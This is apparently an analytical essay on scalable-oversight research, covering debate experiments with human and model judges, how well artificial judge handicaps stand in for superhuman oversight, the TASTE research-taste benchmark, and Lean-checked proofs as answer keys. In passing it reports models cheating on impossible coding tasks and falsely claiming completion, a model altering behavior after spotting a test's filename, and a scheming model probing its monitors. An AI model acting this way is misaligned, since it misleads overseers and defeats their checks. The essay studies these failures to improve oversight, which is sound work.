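| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma 3 4B were statistically significant. Most of these models probably knew many of the facts from their training data, so debate had little to add. Debate closed 37% of the gap between GPT-5.2's accuracy and a ceiling of 100%, compared with 28% for the human judges. The paper's title is too sweeping, because debate helped at least one model judge, and by this measure helped it more than it helped people. The Gemma result is clearer evidence that a weak model may follow bad arguments that would not mislead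 most people.

Carro and colleagues also instructed the models to hold a false belief about the topic, so that they would start out mistaken, but to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief may have been playing the role it was assigned, while a person who keeps a false belief is actually mistaken.

The dataset also has limits. Carro and colleagues took the true statements from reliable sources and wrote the false ones themselves, but no domain experts checked either. In one pair, the statement marked true is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The one marked false is that it paid for exploratory research into them and later changed priorities after concluding they were not viable. The government did fund development of a supersonic airliner until Congress ended the funding in 1971, so a well-informed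 judge could defend part of the "false" statement. The questions also test factual knowledge more than reasoning. Participants agreed not to look anything up, and a short web search would probably have settled many questions.

Running more sessions with the same models does not make them a better substitute for people. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 judgments, but from only eight models. That is enough to measure those eight precisely, but it reveals little about how judges in general differ. Combining the votes of several copies of one model also did little to correct their shared mistakes. Accuracy after a debate was 53.8% with three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and 56.3% with seven, a difference that could be due to chance.

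Model judges are most useful for trying out many versions of a method before testing the best ones on people. For a fair comparison, model and human judges should read the same debates and start with similar unaided accuracy. In this study, most of the models started more than 40 points ahead.

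## Whether artificial gaps resemble superhuman oversight

Every experiment with a handicapped judge relies on the inference that a method that helps this judge on questions with known answers will also help an able judge on questions whose answers nobody knows. In the intended use, the judge is better, because a real supervisor can use all the time, documents and training available. The work is also harder, because the model does things that no person can do. The inference is sound only if the method's effect depends on the size of the gap between judge and model, regardless of how the experimenter produced that gap.

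*Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes scalable oversight as work on tasks where expertise, cost or time limits human evaluation. An experimenter can reproduce a shortage of time or money exactly by giving the judge little of either. But when the model has surpassed every expert, the experimenter can only imitate the shortage of expertise, by choosing a judge who knows less than some other person.

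### What a failure proves

The best argument for these experiments is that they reveal failures. Judges feel much the same whether they have been talked into a wrong answer or helped to a right one. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers for Recchia and colleagues grew more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones, and only an answer key could reveal that. Supporters of artificial tasks add that a method that can't help someone with a short story or a physics puzzle is unlikely to help with superhuman work, so the experiments can rule out bad methods early and with little effort.

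The filter can also remove good methods, because a method may fail only on the substitute. For example, arguments may have failed to help the judges in Parrish and colleagues' study partly because reading them left less time for the story. A supervisor with a whole afternoon would not have that problem. Similarly, a small model may lose track of a rebuttal that most people would follow.

How much a failure should count depends on how often the substitute trips up methods that would really work. Suppose a method has an even chance of working on superhuman systems. A method that works there passes the artificial test 80% of the time, and one that doesn't passes 50% of the time. If the method fails the test, the chance that it works is

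$$\frac{0.5(0.2)}{0.5(0.2)+0.5(0.5)}\approx0.29$$

A pass would raise the chance that the method is good from 50% to only 62%, so a failure is more informative than a pass. But if the handicap makes good methods fail 40% of the time instead of 20%, a failure lowers the chance only to 44%, and the researchers learn very little from the experiment.

These numbers are invented, but they suggest a remedy, which is to repeat the test with a different handicap. A method that fails with a rushed reader, a layperson and a weaker model is probably flawed itself. Debate's results have varied with the handicap. It has usually beaten a single adviser when the judge can't see the source text, but its record is mixed when nothing is hidden.

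### A quotation can't replace a missing step

That mixed record is the basis for an objection to the hidden-story experiments. The judge in those experiments lacks a passage, and reading it would close the gap. A superhuman model's advantage may instead lie in long reasoning, where the judge has every fact but can't tell whether the conclusion follows.

Consider an argument with 100 steps, each of which has a 99% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

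$$0.99^{100}\approx0.37$$

Every step of a 100-step argument can look convincing even though the argument more likely than not contains a mistake. If there is exactly one, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 10% chance of finding it. An opposing debater can help by pointing to the bad step, but only if the debater knows which one it is. If neither side can locate the flaw, quotations can't resolve the dispute. Debate researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

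Experimenters can avoid an artificial gap in information by hiding nothing from the judge, as Kenton, Elasky and their colleagues did. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is a difference in reasoning rather than in access to a text.

Information gaps also exist outside the laboratory. An AI agent may have read a company's entire codebase, or a month of server logs, that its supervisor will never have time to read. The experiments with hidden stories resemble that supervisor's situation fairly closely. They are much less like the situation of a mathematician reading a proof that no human could have found.

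### Errors that nobody chose

Another objection is that the wrong answers in most of these experiments are artificial. A person plants the flaw, or the experimenter assigns a model the false side. Detectors that catch planted errors can be nearly useless on natural ones, and assigned positions cause problems of their own. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to one line of reasoning that fitted a general stance on the topic, because they worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift toward a shared position and express it in different words. A model that had really acquired a false belief, or had learned to hide something, would presumably not need this rule.

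Errors left over after training may also be unusually hard to see. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that training on human approval concentrates a model's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose half of a model's errors are obvious, with a 90% chance that a reviewer catches each one, and the other half are subtle, with a 20% chance. A reviewer catches 55% of them overall. If training then eliminates every error that one reviewer caught, 10% of the obvious errors and 80% of the subtle ones remain. A second, equally skilled reviewer would catch

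$$\frac{0.1(0.9)+0.8(0.2)}{0.1+0.8}\approx0.28$$

An experiment with errors planted in the original proportions would therefore produce a catch rate about twice the real one. Real training is more complicated than this, but experiments have found that training a model on human approval can make its wrong answers harder for people to catch.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect some errors that no human researcher would make and that reviewers would therefore not look for. In their example, an agent writes a test for scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden objective, and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test can read the name and adjust its behavior. A person planting flaws in a research report would probably alter a number or a conclusion and not think of the file name.

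A good reply to this objection is that an experimenter can let errors arise in training and still know the answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did this by training a model against a weaker judge and keeping the answer key for measurement. Another way is to use impossible tasks. If a coding task has no solution, any claim to have solved it is false, and nobody has to plant an error. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. An oversight experiment could show judges a mix of such false claims and true ones, although judges would soon grow suspicious if every hard task turned out to be impossible.

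### From two options to a finished report

A judge in a debate on QuALITY chooses between two answers and knows that exactly one is right. Someone reviewing a long report has no such guarantee and has to work out which claims matter, notice what is missing, and decide when to stop looking. A judge may also reject a flawed solution without being able to name the flaw, so choosing well between two answers doesn't show that the judge could review a report well.

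Even the verdicts may not carry over, because errors are much rarer in ordinary work than in experiments. Take a judge who rejects 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If half the answers are wrong, 89% of the rejections are justified. If only 2% are wrong, the share is

$$\frac{0.02(0.8)}{0.02(0.8)+0.98(0.1)}\approx0.14$$

Six out of seven rejections would then be false alarms, and a busy supervisor might stop paying attention to them.

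The two-option format is defensible as one part of an evaluation, because debate was meant to reduce a large question to a small one that a person can settle. Experimenters can also report false alarms separately and use realistic error rates without creating a new kind of task. But someone still has to show that the large question can be broken into small ones, and most of these experiments don't test this because they start with the small questions.

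### Agreement as an entry requirement

Researchers such as Khan, Recchia and their colleagues discard material on which careful readers or experts disagree, so that the answer key is reliable. The remaining questions have clear answers, unlike the decisions people most want help with.

Bowkis and colleagues propose using completed research to recover some of the missing questions. An experimenter picks a problem that was open when a model's training data ended but has since been solved. Experts could reasonably have disagreed about it at the time, but the experimenter now knows the answer. Older models have earlier cutoffs, so there are more of these problems to choose from, but the advisers being tested are weaker. The selection is still uneven, because researchers tend to settle the questions they can find a way to test.

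A second weakness of agreement is that everyone may be wrong together. Bowkis and colleagues note that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves. Physicists abandoned it after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. If an experimenter in 1880 had asked a panel of leading physicists whether light needs a medium, and used their answer as ground truth, the panel would have largely agreed and a judge who rejected the aether would have been marked wrong.

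Shared blind spots matter most when the answer key is a human opinion about something nobody has observed. They matter far less when the text of a story shows what a character said, or when a set of tests shows whether a program produces the right output on those tests.

### When the parts are contested too

AI safety research contains many questions of this kind. Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute divide research tasks into crisp tasks, which have a clear test of success and answers that experts reliably agree on, and fuzzy tasks, which lack such a test. A fuzzy task may still be easy to judge. For example, most people can tell whether a picture contains a bus without being able to define one. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when human judgment on them is systematically flawed.

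Some plans would have AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, which is research on making AI systems behave as intended. This work would end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation of agents is not scheming. Researchers have to infer that probability from honesty tests, experiments on models trained to misbehave, and measurements of a model's internal workings, because they can't check the estimate by deploying the new agent and waiting to see whether it causes a disaster.

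Debate and similar methods would break this large judgment into smaller ones, which might include how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about whether the next agent is scheming. Experts disagree about that as well. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current methods assume one person can judge each part clearly and correctly. Breaking up the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody has established how often that is true in alignment research.

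The parts also have to be put back together. Suppose ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if an agent is not scheming, and researchers start out thinking that the odds are even. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on one doubtful assumption, so that together they provide no more evidence than a single paper, the probability is

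$$\frac{1}{1+2}\approx0.33$$

The assessment can be far too confident even if every individual paper is right. An experiment in which a judge answers one question at a time can't reveal this failure, however well the judge does.

Plenty of safety research has clearly measurable goals. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents propose training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks already measure. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, calls for more tests of this sort but names some questions that are harder to score, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

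Experiments with artificial gaps are also supposed to help answer that question. To measure how well success on a substitute carries over to the real task, researchers would have to evaluate the real task, and if they could do that, they would not need the substitute. Bowkis and colleagues recognize this problem but still recommend substitutes with known answers. They suggest using completed research, sandwiching, tasks with correlated evidence, and an exercise in which one model hides errors in a collection of papers and people look for them with AI help. Their criticism is therefore more a reason to build different artificial gaps than to stop building them.

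### Ninety-two pairs of research proposals

In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tried to build an answer key for one of the fuzzy tasks, deciding which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. They started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred the questions that might have motivated these proposals. The team discarded some of the questions and added others of their own, ending up with 45, and the model wrote three new proposals for each.

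One of the questions is how to anticipate attacks that a scheming model might invent but the designers of a safety test had not thought of. One proposal written in reply is to measure whether a model gains an advantage from observing the monitoring system around it, for example through delays in its responses. A reader has to guess whether the result would be informative, whether the experiment is feasible and whether anyone has already done it.

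Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals, with four judges per question. They gave each proposal a score from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Then they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Each group of five questions took 90 minutes of solo work and an hour of discussion, which averages ten minutes per proposal.

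Before discussion, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals preferred the same one 53% of the time, about what chance would produce. After discussion, overall agreement was 49%. It reached 68% only for judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, which made up 65 of 353 comparisons.

Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from these confident judgments, keeping a pair if one researcher had strong confidence in both scores and the scores differed by at least two points. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. They also compared proposals written for different questions, which gave them many more pairs. Because one proposal had appeared in 40 of 166 pairs, they limited each proposal to ten. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

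For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues had to estimate human performance indirectly. For each proposal, they randomly picked a score from one of the two researchers who had not discussed it with the person who supplied the label, then compared the two proposals' scores. Ignoring ties, the result agreed with the label 77% of the time across 85 pairs. On the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

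The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. The others ranged down to about 41%, and all were within the range expected from guessing. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would have a standard error of 5.2 points, so 60% is only 1.9 standard errors above chance. If all 19 models plotted in the paper were guessing independently, the best would score 60% or more about four times in ten. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned more, which is better evidence that it was doing more than guessing. Its score rose similarly, from 46% to 58%, when it scored one proposal at a time.

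Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall score of 60% was calculated the same way, it was right on only about 23% of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same question. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often gave the question too much weight. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

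Newer models have not closed the gap. Sarah Wang's rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), found two newer models near chance and one below it. A score near chance may mean that a model can't tell good proposals from bad ones, or that it ranks them by standards the ten researchers don't share. A score well below chance would favor the second explanation, since guessing should get about half the pairs right. With so few pairs, though, a model can fall below 50% by bad luck.

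The comparison between models and people is not quite even. In the comments on the forum version of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers, unlike the models, had discussed their judgments. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked to each other. Another reader thought that ten minutes per proposal was too little time to form a considered opinion, and that the models had not had a proper chance either, because they used few tokens and had no web search.

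### What an expert's label records

The answer key for a story records what happens in it, but a label in TASTE records only which proposal one confident researcher preferred after an hour of discussion. That proposal may not be the better one. Baig and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that human judgment has to serve as ground truth for the tasks that are hardest to verify.

Recordings of the discussions help show whether the researchers' disagreements had correct answers. In 37% of cases, they disagreed because someone had misread the proposal or didn't know about earlier work, or because the proposal was confusing or its relation to the question was unclear. Careful reading would settle most of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. One researcher may well have been right, but nobody had run the experiment.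 In another 21%, the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility, and there may be no correct answer. The remaining 19% had other causes.

Agreement between researchers reveals how accurate the labels are only if one assumes that their mistakes are independent. Suppose every pair has a truly better proposal, and each researcher picks it with probability $a$. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

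$$a^2+(1-a)^2=0.77 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a\approx0.87$$

About 87% of the labels would then be right, so a perfect judge would match them about that often. *FUSE* (2026) compares a model judge with three experts in chemical and biological safety, and treats the experts' agreement with one another as a ceiling on how closely a judge can match their consensus. That isn't true in general, because if mistakes are independent, a judge who is better than the experts can match each of them more often than they match each other.

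Now suppose the researchers share a misconception that affects 30% of the pairs. On those pairs, each of them picks the better proposal only 13% of the time, and on the rest they still pick it 87% of the time. They agree with each other exactly as often as before, on 77% of all pairs, but the share of labels that are right falls to

$$0.7(0.87)+0.3(0.13)\approx0.65$$

A perfect judge would now score 65%, twelve points below the human figure, and would look worse than the people it surpassed. The agreement rate can't distinguish the two cases. TASTE is therefore a reasonable test of whether a model could stand in for these researchers, as Baig and colleagues intend, but a poor test of whether a model, or a judge helped by one, has better judgment than the researchers.

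Other tests of research judgment use outcomes instead of opinions. *TasteVal* (2026) scores an AI system by the results of the experiments it designs. For comparison, 24 specialists each spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field and then attempted a task with the same computing budget and coding agent as the models. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gives models the literature up to 2025 and compares their proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. *TastyBench* tests how well models predict how quickly papers will gather citations, a measure that its creators suspect is flawed.

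| Test | Source of the answer key | How the key can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| TASTE | One confident researcher's preference | Researchers may share a mistake |
| TasteVal | Results of the experiments | It covers only research with a measurable result |
| IdeaTaste | Papers published the following year | A field may pursue poor ideas and neglect good ones |
| TastyBench | Speed of citation | Fashionable papers gather citations too |

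Models beat the experts in TasteVal but trail them in TASTE. Both results can be right, because models may be better than experts at choosing experiments when the choices can be checked against a numerical result, and worse, or just different, when they can only be compared with other researchers' opinions.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has recently begun to supply answer keys that do not depend on agreement or on a human expert who knows the solution. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, usually with one prompt per problem. Checking even one research proof by hand can take a specialist days or longer, and few people know any given area of mathematics well enough to try.

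About 45% of the papers (some 325) came with code that a computer can check, the Xena Project reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Its user writes a theorem as a precise formal statement, then a proof in which every step must follow from the axioms, earlier theorems or previous steps. A small program called the kernel checks each step regardless of how persuasive the explanation is, so a confident tone or a skipped case can't get a bad argument through.

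The kernel verifies the formal statement, and a person still has to confirm that this statement means what the paper claims. Lean's natural numbers, for example, start at zero and have no negatives, so the language defines 3 − 5 as 0. The statement

$$a-b\ge 0$$

is therefore true in Lean for all natural numbers $a$ and $b$, although as ordinary arithmetic it is false whenever $b$ is larger. Reading a statement and its definitions is usually far less work than reading the proof, which is why a proof checker saves so much effort. But the remaining task is a human judgment, and it can go wrong.

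For papers without such code, readers have to rely on the prose. Because of a sign error, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after posting them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). People who plant flaws try to imitate unintentional errors like this one.

An experimenter could turn the checked papers into an oversight test. The judge might be a mathematician from a neighboring field who chooses between a theorem and its negation after two models argue for them in ordinary prose. A Lean proof has already established which is true. To test whether judges can find a flaw, the experimenter could alter one intermediate claim in a proof and use a computer to prove that the altered claim is false. A false intermediate claim is a real error even if the theorem itself is true. The experimenter would also need to check the original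 prose, because a correct formal proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying explanation is correct.

This design would meet several of the objections. The judge could read everything but would still have to follow the reasoning. No panel of experts would have to agree, so their shared blind spots could not affect the answer key. Barnes and colleagues had to choose physics puzzles they could follow, but with a proof checker, the experimenter can know that a judge was wrong about a theorem that no one on the team understands. Explaining the judge's mistake would then be hard.

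Barring the judge from running Lean is an artificial restriction, but it puts the judge in the same position as someone reading one of the roughly 400 manuscripts that came without code. Those manuscripts could also provide a small test of whether results on known answers extend to unknown ones. Judges would give verdicts on them now, with and without an oversight method, and the experimenter would score the verdicts as people or models formalized the proofs. If a method that had helped on the checked papers also helped on these, it would have worked on questions whose answers nobody had confirmed at the time. The two groups of papers may differ, since some areas of mathematics are easier to formalize than others. Also, a failed attempt to formalize a proof would not show that the proof is wrong.

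The debate experiments by Michael, Khan, Kenton, Elasky and their colleagues all used answer keys other than checked proofs. The closest are the programming problems that Elasky and colleagues scored with tests, and the competition-style mathematics on which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model. A program may pass the tests and still contain a bug, and a mathematical solution can reach the right final answer through faulty reasoning. A checked proof rules out both problems for the formal statement.

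Theoretical physics offers a similar source of questions, though with a weaker answer key. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes the summary of TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished research problems with verifiable answers. A leading specialist could typically solve one in a day or less, while experts in adjacent specialties would need considerably longer. Those experts would make good judges because they are capable but lack the specific expertise required. However, GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem. That leaves only one mistake for a judge to catch, so an experimenter would again have to make the model argue for wrong answers.

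Mathematics might supply more natural mistakes. OpenAI's manuscripts cover fewer than a tenth of the problems the model received, and some of its attempts at the others may have produced convincing but false proofs. To use them, an experimenter would need the failed attempts and a way to show that each is wrong, such as a checked counterexample to one of its claims.

Bowkis and colleagues give proving a mathematical result as their example of a crisp task, and proof checkers can supply known answers only for tasks of that kind. A proof checker can confirm that a training method has some property under stated assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe a real model or that the property is the one people should care about. Nobody has a formal statement of "this agent is not scheming" for Lean to check, and writing one would require the same contested judgments that the proof was supposed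 to replace.
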